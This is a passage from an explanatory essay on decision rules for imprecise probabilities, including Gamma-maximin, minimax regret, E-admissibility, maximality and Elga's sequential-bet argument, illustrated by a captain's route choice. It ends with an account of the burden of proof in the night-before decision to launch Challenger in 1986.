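In other cases, gamma-maximin's advice is hard to accept. This example is adapted from Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*. A coin may be biased to any degree. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays £1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads, and a penny otherwise. The worst case for both bets is a coin that always lands tails, which makes the first worth nothing and the second worth a penny. Gamma-maximin therefore recommends the bet on ten heads in a row, even though with a fair coin that bet is worth about a penny and the bet on one head is worth 50 pence.

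### Weighting the best and worst cases

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed a way to be less pessimistic. The captain gives a weight α, between 0 and 1, to the highest expected loss of each option and the remaining weight to the lowest. She then minimises

α × max *L*(*a*, *p*) + (1 − α) × min *L*(*a*, *p*).

Here α is the weight on the worst case, though some authors put it on the best case. The formula gives 10 + 50α for the strait, 37.8 + 9α for going round and 38 + 10α for anchoring. The strait scores lowest if α is below about 0.68, and going round does if α is higher. At α = 1 the rule becomes Gamma-maximin.

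Hurwicz's rule also accounts for the choices in Ellsberg's urn problem if α is above one half. A captain with an α of 0.6 would bet on red and on "black or yellow", like the people Ellsberg had in mind, but would still sail the strait. So a dislike of unknown chances doesn't always lead to the option with the narrowest range.

No weight makes anchoring the best option, although anchoring beats both alternatives whenever *p* is above 0.417. This is because the rule uses only the two ends of each option's range and ignores which value of *p* produces each end. Going round is slightly better than anchoring at both ends, 37.8 against 38 and 46.8 against 48. But going round costs 37.8 when *p* is 0.1, whereas anchoring costs 38 when *p* is 0.6, and at 0.6 going round costs 46.8.

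It is also unclear where the weight should come from. Bradley mentions a proposal to prefer one option to another only if it does better at every weight. For the captain, this still rules out anchoring but doesn't decide between the strait and going round. It doesn't help with the bet on ten heads in a row either, since that bet is a penny better at both ends of its range and so does better at every weight.

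Another kind of weighting suits a captain who has a best estimate but only partly trusts it. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, describe a rule that Hodges and Lehmann proposed in 1952. It averages the expected loss at the best estimate and the worst actual loss, giving the expected loss more weight the more the agent trusts the estimate. If the captain's estimate is 0.35 and she gives it half the weight, the scores are 67.5 for the strait, 48.2 for going round and 46.5 for anchoring, so the rule recommends anchoring. It would recommend the strait only if her trust in the estimate were above 0.86. A captain who only partly trusts her best estimate may therefore have good reason not to act on it.

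### Minimising regret

The rules so far compare losses directly. Savage proposed comparing each option with the best that the agent could have done. In the version that suits a range of probabilities, the regret of option *a* at probability *p* is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any option has at that probability:

*R*(*a*, *p*) = *L*(*a*, *p*) − min *L*(*b*, *p*), where *b* runs over all the options.

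The captain chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. In this example, each option's largest regret falls at one end of the range, so she only needs to check 0.1 and 0.6.

| Option | Regret if *p* = 0.1 | Regret if *p* = 0.6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail the strait | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Go round | 27.8 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Anchor | 38 | 0 | 38 |

The rule about avoiding regret recommends that the captain sail the strait, even though it is the only route on which she could lose 100. Avoiding the strait also brings a loss if the storm is probably elsewhere, and the rule counts that loss in full.

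Many textbooks calculate regret from the actual losses in each state instead. If the storm is elsewhere, the best possible loss is 0 and the regrets are 0 for the strait, 36 for going round and 50 for anchoring. If it is in the strait, the best possible loss is 30 and the regrets are 70, 24 and 0. The largest regrets are therefore 70, 36 and 50, so by this method the captain should go round. The result is the same as if every probability from 0 to 1 were allowed. This method suits someone with no evidence, but the captain has evidence that *p* is no higher than 0.6, and the strait's regret would be largest above that point. She should therefore prefer the version that uses the admissible probabilities.

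The regret rule handles the two bets on the coin well. Someone who bets on one head gives up at most a penny, while someone who bets on ten heads in a row can give up about 69 pence. Bradley thinks the rule deserves more attention for this reason, though he warns that applying it takes a lot of calculation.

Its main drawback is that an option nobody chooses can affect the choice between the others. Suppose the captain calculates regret state by state, as in the textbooks, and hears that the strait is closed, leaving only going round and anchoring. Their largest regrets are now 24 and 14, so she should anchor. Before the closure she was going to go round, so losing a route she had already rejected has changed her choice. Bradley compares this kind of switch to a diner who orders chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and asks for steak.

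With regret calculated over the admissible probabilities, the captain would go round if the strait were closed, and would still take the strait if either of the other routes were closed. But in other cases, this version of the rule can switch its recommendation oddly when the available options change. One of Bradley's examples uses a coin of unknown bias and two bets. One bet wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, and the other wins £10 on tails and loses £5 on heads. Someone who minimises regret will accept either bet if it is the only one on offer, but will decline both if both are on offer and she may take at most one.

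### Rules that may permit several options

Each of these rules usually selects a single option. Levi and others think the evidence sometimes doesn't justify such a definite answer, and that a rule should then permit more than one option. Jansen and colleagues, like Bradley, picture the admissible probabilities as a committee whose members each hold one value of *p*.

An option *a* is *E-admissible* if it has the lowest expected loss for at least one admissible *p*, meaning that *L*(*a*, *p*) ≤ *L*(*b*, *p*) for every option *b*. The strait is best for admissible values of *p* below 0.417, and anchoring is best for those above it. At 0.417 the two tie at an expected loss of 41.7, compared with 43.5 for going round. Going round is not best for any admissible *p*, so the captain may sail the strait or anchor.

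An option *a* is *maximal* if no single rival beats it at every admissible *p*, that is, if for every option *b* there is an admissible *p* such that *L*(*a*, *p*) ≤ *L*(*b*, *p*). E-admissibility differs only in requiring the same *p* for every rival. Going round beats the strait if *p* is above 0.439 and beats anchoring if *p* is below 0.368. Neither rival therefore beats going round throughout the range, so it is maximal. The strait and anchoring are also maximal, so the captain may choose any of the three.

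*Interval dominance* is even more permissive. It excludes an option only if its minimum expected loss is higher than some rival's maximum expected loss. Of the three routes, going round has the smallest maximum, 46.8. All three have minimum expected losses below that, so the rule excludes none of them.

Troffaes's six bets show the difference between maximality and interval dominance. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The first has the higher expected gain at every admissible probability, so maximality excludes the second. Interval dominance does not, because the second bet's expected gain could be as high as 2.78, and the highest guaranteed expected gain among the six bets is 2.35. Both rules exclude a bet that pays 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails, because its expected gain is never above 2.3. Troffaes treats interval dominance as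 a quick first check. It requires only the highest and lowest expected gain of each option, whereas maximality requires a comparison of every pair.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg discussed a stricter way to compare ranges, which permits an option only if its worst expected result is at least as good as the best expected result of every rival. This would give the captain no advice, because all her ranges overlap. The instruction to choose only what is certified safe would also give her no advice.

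E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance share the advantage that narrowing the range of probabilities with new evidence never adds a permitted option. If a better forecast showed that *p* was between 0.1 and 0.4, the strait would be the only E-admissible option and the only maximal one, though interval dominance would still permit going round. Gamma-maximin lacks this advantage. It recommends anchoring when there is no evidence about *p*, but going round when the range narrows to between 0.1 and 0.6.

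A captain who finds the strait and anchoring both permitted may want another way to compare them. Jansen and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the admissible set each option is best over. The strait is best over a stretch of 0.32 and anchoring over a stretch of 0.18. These lengths show how sensitive each verdict is to the exact value of *p*. Reading them as odds of about two to one in favour of the strait would assume that *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, and the forecasts don't support that assumption any more than they support a single value.

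### Is it rational to choose an option that is never best?

Levi and the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld object to rules that allow the captain to go round, because going round doesn't have the lowest expected loss at any probability. This differs from the objection to blocking neither shaft, which was that the rescuers knew it was not the best option in fact. The captain also knows this about going round, since the strait is best if the storm is elsewhere and anchoring is best if the storm is in the strait. But blocking neither shaft had the lowest expected loss over most of the range of probabilities.

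Levi argues that even a strict Bayesian who doesn't know her own probability can reject such an option, because another option is better whatever her probability turns out to be. Anchoring is better than going round if *p* is above 0.368, and the strait is better than going round if *p* is below 0.439. Between those values, both are better.

If the captain doesn't know *p* and averages over its possible values, she gets another value between 0.1 and 0.6, where going round still isn't best. Going round therefore differs from drug A, the compromise open to Jackson's doctor, which is best when the doctor averages over the possible states. The case for going round as a compromise depends on the captain refusing to average at all.

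A second argument against going round uses a die. Suppose the captain rolls it, sails the strait on a one or a two, and anchors otherwise. Before she rolls, her expected loss is 33.3 if the storm is elsewhere (a third of 0 plus two thirds of 50) and 53.3 if it is in the strait (a third of 100 plus two thirds of 30). The corresponding losses from going round are 36 and 54. Rolling the die has the lower expected loss in both cases, so it is better than going round at every value of *p*.

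The captain's case is an instance of a general result that Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. If a problem has finitely many states, and the set of admissible probabilities is convex and includes its boundary, as the captain's range does, then for any option that is never best, some random mixture of the other options beats it at every admissible probability. In their example, one bet pays 1 in the first of two states, a second pays 1 in the other state, and a third pays 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state is between 25 and 75 per cent. Gamma-maximin selects the third bet, because either of the others might be worth only 0.25. Yet tossing a fair coin to decide between those other two is worth 0.5 in either state.

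Gamma-maximin recommends choosing by rolling a die, if the captain may do so. If she sails the strait on a one and anchors on any other roll, her expected loss is 41.7 wherever the storm is, compared with up to 46.8 if she goes round. A captain who follows the rule and still goes round must therefore think that she may not, or should not, leave the choice to chance.

That view has some merit. An owner may object to a die deciding the ship's course, and once the die has landed on a one, the captain faces the full danger of the strait. Levi himself treats choices where every such lottery is available as the exception. Bradley asks why an option should be irrational merely because it would lose to a lottery that isn't available.

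Another reason Bradley prefers maximality to E-admissibility is that, under E-admissibility, an option can be acceptable against each rival separately but unacceptable against both together. Bradley finds this strange. If the strait were the only alternative, going round would be E-admissible, because it is best when *p* is above 0.439. If anchoring were the only alternative, going round would also be E-admissible, because it is best when *p* is below 0.368. When all three options are available, going round is not E-admissible, because *p* cannot be both above 0.439 and below 0.368.

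Levi sees nothing strange in this. On his view, someone who takes an E-admissible option claims only that it is best on some probability she hasn't ruled out, not that it is better than the alternatives. Adding a third option can change which options meet that condition. He adds that maximality leaves out a difference that matters. Suppose the outcome of going round improved by 3 in both states. Going round would then be the best option for values of *p* between about 0.40 and 0.45, so E-admissibility would start to permit it. Maximality would give the same answer as before, because it already permitted going round when no single rival was better throughout the range.

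Jansen and colleagues propose a compromise that permits a maximal option only if the committee members who prefer it to one alternative are close enough in opinion to those who prefer it to another. The decision maker sets how close they must be. Members who prefer going round to the strait put *p* at 0.439 or more, and those who prefer it to anchoring put *p* at 0.368 or less, so the captain could go round if she tolerated a gap of about 0.07. This captures the sense in which going round is nearly a reasonable choice, but she would also have to justify the tolerance she set.

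Levi and Seidenfeld seem to have the stronger argument when the captain can use a die, because going round then has a higher expected loss than using the die, wherever the storm is. When she can't use one, the argument is closer, because which alternative to going round has the lowest expected loss depends on *p*, which she doesn't know. Still, a captain who goes round should be able to say what she gains by it, and she can say only that it limits her worst expected loss.

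### Levi's rule: caution as a second test

Levi gives caution a smaller role. The captain first eliminates every option that is not E-admissible. If more than one is left, she compares them for security, meaning how bad things could get. Going round is not E-admissible. The highest expected loss is 60 for the strait and 48 for anchoring, so she should anchor. She should also anchor if she measures security by the worst actual loss, which is 100 for the strait and at most 50 for anchoring.

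The rule also recommends the choices people make when betting on Ellsberg's urn. Betting on red and betting on black are both E-admissible because black may be more or less likely than red. The rule then selects red because it is more secure. Levi can therefore explain these choices without permitting an option that is never best.

Gamma-maximin compares all three options for security and selects going round, which has a worst expected loss of 46.8. Levi's rule first excludes any option that is not best under any admissible probability, and only then compares the rest for security. It therefore rejects going round and selects anchoring, even though anchoring has a slightly higher worst expected loss of 48.

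However, the rule makes her choice depend on an option she doesn't take. If the strait is closed, going round becomes E-admissible, because it beats anchoring when *p* is low. It is also more secure than anchoring, so she goes round. If the strait reopens, going round is no longer E-admissible, and she anchors in the bay instead. Bradley considers this a serious objection to the rule.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends choices that vary with the available options. He argues that a rational agent should look for a robust option instead of trying to avoid unknown probabilities as such, and that what is robust depends on the alternatives. When the strait is closed, going round is the captain's best response to the possibility that *p* is low, but it loses that purpose when the strait is open, because sailing through it is a better response. This makes her switch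 easier to understand than the diner's, though only the security test explains why she then anchors instead of sailing the strait.

Gamma-maximin never leads to such switches, because each option's score doesn't depend on the other options. But Seidenfeld has also objected that it can give bad advice in a sequence of choices.

### The verdicts compared

The table collects the answers for the captain.

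| Rule | Permitted options |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss at *p* = 0.35 | Strait |
| Lowest expected loss at *p* = 0.5 | Anchor |
| Wald's rule (lowest worst actual loss) | Anchor |
| Gamma-maximin | Go round |
| Hurwicz, weight on the worst case below 0.68 | Strait |
| Hurwicz, weight on the worst case above 0.68 | Go round |
| Hodges and Lehmann, half trust in *p* = 0.35 | Anchor |
| Minimax regret over the admissible probabilities | Strait |
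| Minimax regret state by state | Go round |
| E-admissibility | Strait, anchor |
| Maximality | All three |
| Interval dominance | All three |
| Levi's rule | Anchor |

For each of the three routes, at least one serious decision rule recommends that route alone. The captain therefore can't justify her choice just by naming a rule that supports it, since she could have done the same for either alternative. She needs a reason for using that rule, and ideally she should choose the rule before she sees which route it favours.

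None of the rules requires a certified option. Anyone who says the captain has no rational choice because all three routes fail the owner's limit must reject every rule in the table. In *On indeterminate probabilities*, a reprint of his 1974 paper, Levi (2016) also treats the lack of a guarantee as the start of the problem. He advises an agent who has no guarantee against failure to make failure as improbable as she can. That advice is incomplete for the captain, who has only a range of probabilities and for whom some failures are much worse than others.

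The rules also agree about some options. Suppose the captain could turn back to port, at a cost of 60 wherever the storm is. Every rule in the table would exclude this option, because going round costs less in either case (36 or 54), even though turning back may look prudent when no route ahead is safe. Bradley finds a flaw in each rule he considers, but he thinks a rational agent must at least reject an option if every admissible probability favours the same alternative over it.

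## Two bets in a row: which decision rules survive the main objections

The captain had one choice to make, but people who can't show that any option is safe often have to choose again soon afterwards. A rule that looks reasonable for one choice can go wrong over two. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) used this problem to argue that perfectly rational people always assign a single probability to each proposition.

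Someone offers a woman two bets, one right after the other, on a claim H about which she knows very little, for example that it will rain tomorrow in a town she has never visited. She knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing about H between them, and cares only about the money. Let *p* be the probability of H, which on her evidence may be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8.

| | Gain if H is true | Gain if H is false | Expected gain | At *p* = 0.1 | At *p* = 0.8 |
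|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25*p* | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet 2 | $15 | −$10 | 25*p* − 10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she refuses both bets she gets nothing, although she could have had $5 for certain. A person with a single probability *p* would never refuse both, because bet 1 is worth taking if *p* is below 0.6 and bet 2 if *p* is above 0.4, and every value of *p* meets at least one of these conditions.

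Gamma-maximin, applied to each bet alone, leads her to refuse both, because the lowest expected gain is −$5 for bet 1 and −$7.50 for bet 2, while refusing guarantees zero. E-admissibility and maximality permit each refusal but don't require it. Refusing bet 1 is best if *p* is above 0.6, refusing bet 2 is best if *p* is below 0.4, and her evidence rules out neither. No single value of *p* supports both refusals, but evaluating the bets one at a time doesn't reveal this.

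A safety standard has the same weakness. Suppose an option counts as safe if its expected gain can't be negative. Neither bet can then be shown to be safe on its own, but the two together can. An inspector who examined the bets separately would approve neither and miss the only way to make money without risk.

### What Elga concludes

Elga holds that no perfectly rational person would refuse both bets. He argues that no plausible rule for choosing with a set of probabilities forbids refusing both, and concludes that a rational person's probabilities must be single numbers. He describes the argument as a variant of the diachronic Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts individually but that together guarantee a loss. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bets come at different times.

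However, the woman only fails to win money; she doesn't lose any. Schervish and colleagues prove that someone who follows Gamma-maximin, E-admissibility or maximality can't be led into a certain loss by bets that the rule strictly favours over not betting. Each such bet has a positive expected gain at every admissible probability, so the bets combined do too, which would be impossible if together they lost money in every state.

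This is less reassuring than it sounds, because whether an outcome counts as a loss or a missed gain depends on the starting point. If the woman begins $5 in debt, taking both bets clears the debt, and refusing both leaves her with a certain loss she could have avoided. The debt lowers every outcome equally, so it doesn't change what any of the three rules recommends. The gardener and the rescuers also have no neutral option to use as a starting point.

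Elga's argument also doesn't determine which probability she should have. With any *p* up to 0.4 she can take bet 1 alone, with any *p* from 0.6 upwards she can take bet 2 alone, and in between she can take both. All these choices pass his test. The argument shows that her choices should fit together, but it doesn't show that her evidence supports a particular probability.

### Choosing a whole plan

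One reply is that she should compare the four rows of the table and choose a plan before the first offer. Refusing both bets is worse than taking both at every value of *p*, so all three rules exclude it. Gamma-maximin selects both bets. E-admissibility and maximality permit either bet alone or both.

A follower of Gamma-maximin will take both bets even without a plan if she looks ahead and considers her combined winnings. Once she has taken bet 1, adding bet 2 guarantees her $5, whereas stopping at bet 1 leaves an expected gain that may be as low as −$5. She can foresee that she will take bet 2, so she takes bet 1. She refuses both only if she evaluates each bet as though the other didn't exist.

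But looking ahead doesn't always save her. In *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005) work through an example adapted from Seidenfeld, which is simpler with a fair coin. An event E has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. For 40 cents she can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads and E happens, or if it lands tails and E doesn't. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average whatever the probability of E, so she expects to gain 10 cents.

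For 35 cents she can instead watch the coin land first, and then choose between a dollar bet on E, a dollar bet against E and a certain 40 cents. If she bets on E after heads and against E after tails, she gets the equivalent of the ticket for 5 cents less. But after the coin has landed, either bet might be worth only 25 cents, so under Gamma-maximin she would take the 40 cents, for a gain of 5 cents. She foresees this and buys the more expensive ticket, paying an extra 5 cents to avoid making the later decision. The same feature of the rule can lead people to refuse free information.

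She could avoid the extra cost by choosing the cheaper plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Schwarz distinguishes plans a person could rationally choose from plans she could rationally carry out at each step. Under Gamma-maximin, the cheaper plan is rational to choose but not to carry out. After the toss, the rule forbids the bet the plan requires, so she could stick to the plan only by giving up the rule.

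When a woman who planned to take both of Elga's bets has taken the first, E-admissibility and maximality both permit her to take the second, so she never has to break either rule to keep to her plan. Planning is therefore a better defence of these permissive rules than of Gamma-maximin.

### Letting earlier choices limit later ones

Suppose she made no plan and has already refused bet 1. On one view, she must now take bet 2, because refusing bet 1 was best only if *p* was at least 0.6, nothing she knows about H has changed, and bet 2 is worth taking whenever *p* is that high.

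The objection is that her neighbour, who never heard of bet 1, is free to refuse bet 2 and she is not, although both women have the same evidence and face the same possible gains from now on. *Rational decision making with imprecise probabilities* identifies two assumptions behind the difficulty. People who use sets of probabilities may end up with a plan that another plan beats if they disregard the rest of the decision tree at each choice and also work backwards from their later choices. The economist Mark Machina showed that dropping the first assumption avoids the difficulty, although it can make the theory more complicated.

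Dropping it seems reasonable in the woman's case. Her refusal doesn't change the value of bet 2, but if she refused because she treated H as fairly likely, she has no excuse for treating it as unlikely a minute later. The argument is weaker if her refusal wasn't based on any view about H and was merely something the rule permitted.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also think that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices, and that Elga's argument needs assumptions that are too strong. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* that Elga does not establish his conclusion. He adds that theories with single probabilities have serious trouble representing agnosticism.

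Sarah Moss defends a more permissive view in a 2015 paper on time-slice epistemology, which assesses a person's rationality at each moment rather than over time. On this view, a woman who refuses both bets may have done nothing irrational at either moment. That would be easier to accept if years had passed between the offers or her values had changed, but the woman in Elga's example knows about both bets from the start and could have had the $5 within a minute.

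### When it is indeterminate what is permitted

Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) answers Elga by treating "permitted" like a vague word. An option is definitely permitted if it is permitted under every admissible probability function, and definitely forbidden if it is forbidden under every one. Otherwise, there is no fact about whether it is permitted.

On this view, it is indeterminate whether the woman may refuse bet 1, and it is also indeterminate whether she may refuse bet 2. But at every value of *p*, at least one of the refusals is a mistake. So if she refuses both, she has definitely made a mistake, although there may be no fact about which refusal was mistaken.

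Rinard's view also gives a new answer to the puzzle about certification. An agent always has at least one permitted option, because every admissible probability makes some option best, but there may be no option that is definitely permitted. The captain would be definitely wrong to go round the islands. It would be indeterminate whether she may take the strait, and also whether she may anchor, while E-admissibility permits both.

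Rinard's view has an awkward consequence for people who dislike unknown chances. Suppose someone makes the usual pair of choices about Ellsberg's urn, giving up a little money each time. No single probability fits both choices, so Rinard's view rules out the pair, just as it rules out refusing both of Elga's bets. Bradley (2018), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, finds that this kind of caution is hard to justify under any of the rules of Moss, Rinard and Rohan Sud when it extends over time. Since such caution is one of the main reasons for using sets of probabilities, he thinks an adequate rule has yet to be found.

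### Rules that forbid their own use

Poor results in a single sequence of bets may seem a weak reason to reject a decision rule. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, points out that a rule that works badly in one situation may make up for it in others. He proposes using each rule to assess its own performance over all the decisions a person might face. A rule is *self-undermining* if, by its own standard, the person should not choose as it recommends. Pettigrew argues that no such rule can be correct, because following the correct theory of rational choice can't be irrational.

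Elga's bets can illustrate the test. Suppose the woman will receive only one of the two offers, with an even chance of each, and must leave instructions with a broker. If the broker accepts whichever bet is offered, she gains $2.50 on average if H is true (half of −$10 plus half of $15) and the same if H is false. If he refuses, she gains nothing. Gamma-maximin therefore requires her to have him accept. But if she waits and answers the offer herself, the rule requires her to refuse either bet. She faces only one bet, so one can't defend the rule by saying that a person's choices at different times needn't fit together.

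In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) obtain the same result from Ellsberg's urn. In one problem, a person chooses between a bet that pays £10 if the ball is red and a bet that pays £11 if it is black and £1 otherwise. In the other, she chooses between a bet that pays £10 if the ball is black or yellow and a bet that pays £1 if it is black and £11 otherwise. Gamma-maximin selects the £10 bet in both. If the two problems are equally likely, these bets pay £5 on average whatever the ball's colour, while the two rejected bets would pay £6.

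People sometimes have good reason to restrict their own later choices. Ulysses had his sailors bind him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to cloud his judgement. The woman's judgement, however, is as clear when she hears the offer as it was when she instructed the broker.

A defender of Gamma-maximin might say that the rule applies only to ordinary choices, not to choices between policies. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that every choice between policies has a matching ordinary choice with the same probabilities and payoffs, so the defender would have to explain why the rule should treat the two differently. A defender might also object that even odds between two hand-picked problems are contrived. Pettigrew and colleagues reply with a more general theorem. Suppose a person has precise probabilities for which problem she will face and is sure, whatever her probability for the state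 of the world, that it won't be one where options tie. Gamma-maximin then forbids every policy except those that maximise expected gain for one admissible probability throughout. Yet when applied case by case, Gamma-maximin often selects options that fit no such policy.

E-admissibility does better. If the problem she faces is independent of the state of the world, it permits exactly the policies that maximise expected gain for a single admissible *p*. Each choice in such a policy is also E-admissible on its own, so she can always follow the rule case by case without adopting a policy it forbids. But it does forbid some policies whose separate choices are all E-admissible, including "refuse whichever bet comes". Maximality gives the same results under the conditions of the theorem about Gamma-maximin, and may permit more policies if she has only a vague idea of which problems are coming.

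These results are weaker than Pettigrew's 2023 claim that E-admissibility and maximality also undermine themselves. His earlier calculation assigned a probability to each way of breaking a tie between permitted options. The later paper also covers people who decide in advance how they will pick, and the objection fails for them.

Passing the test doesn't show that a rule is right. As Pettigrew says, a rule that permitted everything would pass. Wald's rule also passes, because the woman might face a problem in which every option has the worst possible outcome. The worst case is therefore equally bad whichever rule she uses, so no rule does better than Wald's by its own standard.

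The remaining drawback of E-admissibility is that someone who follows it must coordinate her choices across problems, most of which will never arise. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that one may doubt the value of this. They also ask how such a person differs from someone who has a single probability and thinks the evidence would have allowed others. She chooses as though she had a single probability, but she still regards the permitted options as incomparable, so a small improvement in one of them needn't lead her to prefer it.

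### Tossing a coin between permitted options

In the broker's case, it is a mistake to toss a coin when a rule permits several options, though this may seem the fairest way to avoid favouring one without a reason. Whether or not H is true, she gains $1.25 on average if he tosses a fair coin to decide whether to accept, half of what she would gain if he always accepted.

Pettigrew and colleagues show that E-admissibility generally forbids a policy that gives every permitted option some chance, and that maximality forbids it under the stricter conditions mentioned above. The same problem arises for a person who tosses no coin but doesn't know which permitted option she will pick, if she assigns each a definite probability.

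This is consistent with the earlier finding that a captain who rolled a die between the strait and the bay would do better than one who went round the islands. The strait and the bay tie at *p* = 5/12, which is within her range, and at that value rolling a die is as good as either, so E-admissibility lets her roll it once. Rolling a die on every voyage is harder to defend, because routes with different losses tie at different values of *p* and no single value supports every roll. The woman facing a hundred identical doors doesn't have this problem, since the doors are equally good on all her evidence.

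Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, examines several justifications for random choice and concludes that it is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences. Rolling a die can help someone who needs to act and has a real tie, but it is a poor general method for dealing with ignorance.

### Do permissive rules allow too much?

Maximality permits the captain to take any of the three routes. The less she knows, the more options it tends to permit, so it may help her least when she most needs help. It also lets her choose for bad reasons. If the owner pays a bonus for early arrival, she can sail the strait for the bonus and truthfully say that the rule allowed it.

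A contributor to *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a LessWrong forum discussion, would first try giving a single probability with a note on how easily it might change. The captain would then have a definite answer, but the note wouldn't make her number any less arbitrary.

Defenders of permissive rules reply that a rule shouldn't rank options when the evidence doesn't support a ranking. According to *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020), the options that a rule doesn't reject need not count as chosen, because they may be incomparable on the available information. So the captain who sails the strait for her bonus can't claim that maximality selected the strait over the alternatives, only that it didn't rule the strait out.

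She may still feel strongly that one route must be right. *How to not do decision theory backwards* argues that such a feeling isn't itself a reason to choose that route, and that any justification has to come from the considerations behind the feeling. If she can find some, she should add them to the problem. If she can't, the feeling gives her no reason to call the rule too weak.

This reply seems right about what the evidence shows, but she still has to choose a route. Some authors suggest consulting an expert or gathering more evidence when a rule leaves several options open. Pettigrew and colleagues ask why that wasn't among the options to begin with. Levi's second test gives an answer by picking the most secure of the E-admissible options. But someone who applies it to Elga's bets one at a time will refuse both, because refusing is E-admissible each time and more secure than betting.

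Coordination is a better check on the captain. The ship's owner can look through her log and see, without knowing the true probability, whether any single value of *p* fits all the choices she made on similar forecasts. No value will fit if she treated storms in the strait as unlikely whenever there was a bonus and as likely whenever she wanted a rest.

### What each rule must give up

Minimising regret over the admissible probabilities does well with Elga's bets. The expected gain from taking bet 1 is at most $5 lower than from refusing it, whereas the expected gain from refusing can be $12.50 lower than from taking it. For bet 2, the corresponding figures are $7.50 and $10. The woman therefore takes both bets, even if she considers them one at a time. In any choice between two options that depends on one unknown probability, this rule picks the same option as maximising expected gain using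 the middle of the probability range, here 0.45. The rule's difficulties arise when there are three or more options.

| Rule | Elga's bets, taken one at a time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain at a single probability | Takes at least one | Needs a number that the evidence may not support |
| Wald's rule | Refuses both | Ignores what is known about the probabilities |
| Gamma-maximin | Refuses both | Forbids as a policy what it requires case by case |
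| Hurwicz, weight on the worst case above 0.71 | Refuses both | Needs a weight that nothing in the evidence fixes |
| Minimax regret over the admissible probabilities | Takes both | An option that nobody takes can change the choice |
| E-admissibility | May refuse both | Gives no single answer, and choices need coordinating |
| Maximality | May refuse both | As for E-admissibility, and permits options that are never best |
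| Interval dominance | May refuse both | Permits options that one rival beats at every admissible probability |
| Levi's rule | Refuses both | Its test for security brings back the problem with separate bets |
| Rinard's view | Indeterminate for each bet | Often can't say that any option is definitely permitted |

These objections seriously weaken Gamma-maximin as a rule for separate choices, though it can still be used to compare complete plans. E-admissibility holds up best among the rules that don't require a single number, provided the agent applies it to plans and policies. She must then decide in advance how to pick among the options it leaves open, and stick to that decision when she chooses.

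## The Challenger launch of 1986: delay, default options and the burden of proof

Organisations that face such choices often agree on a *default option*, which they follow unless someone proves the case for another. The burden of proof is then on whoever wants the change. They rarely write down losses and admissible probabilities. NASA's default was to keep the space shuttle on the ground until each contractor had certified its part as ready to fly. On the night of 27 January 1986, the burden of proof shifted to those who wanted to delay the launch. Challenger lifted off the next morning and broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing the seven people on board.

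### The night before the launch

The main account of that night is the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former Secretary of State William Rogers. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, with a primary ring in each joint and a secondary ring behind it. Since 1982, NASA had listed the O-rings as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the vehicle.

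High crosswinds stopped a launch attempt on January 27, and managers rescheduled the launch for 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, when hot gas got past the primary rings and blackened the grease behind them. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, feared that colder rings would be too stiff to seal in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a telephone conference on the evening of the 27th, Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

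Managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project for NASA, did not accept this. Boisjoly, asked to quantify his concern, said he lacked the data. Someone mentioned that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy of Marshall said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, the project's manager, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He later accepted that he might have complained about having to wait until April.

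Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves. The company told Marshall that the temperature data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching.

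Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall it was ready to fly, but that evening it had found itself trying to show that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, told Boisjoly that the engineers could never have proved this, because five of the seals held on launch day.

Other things went wrong besides the burden of proof. The launch director and the two senior officials above the booster project never heard about the engineers' objection. The launch director testified that he would have waited for the temperature to reach 53°F if he had known. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

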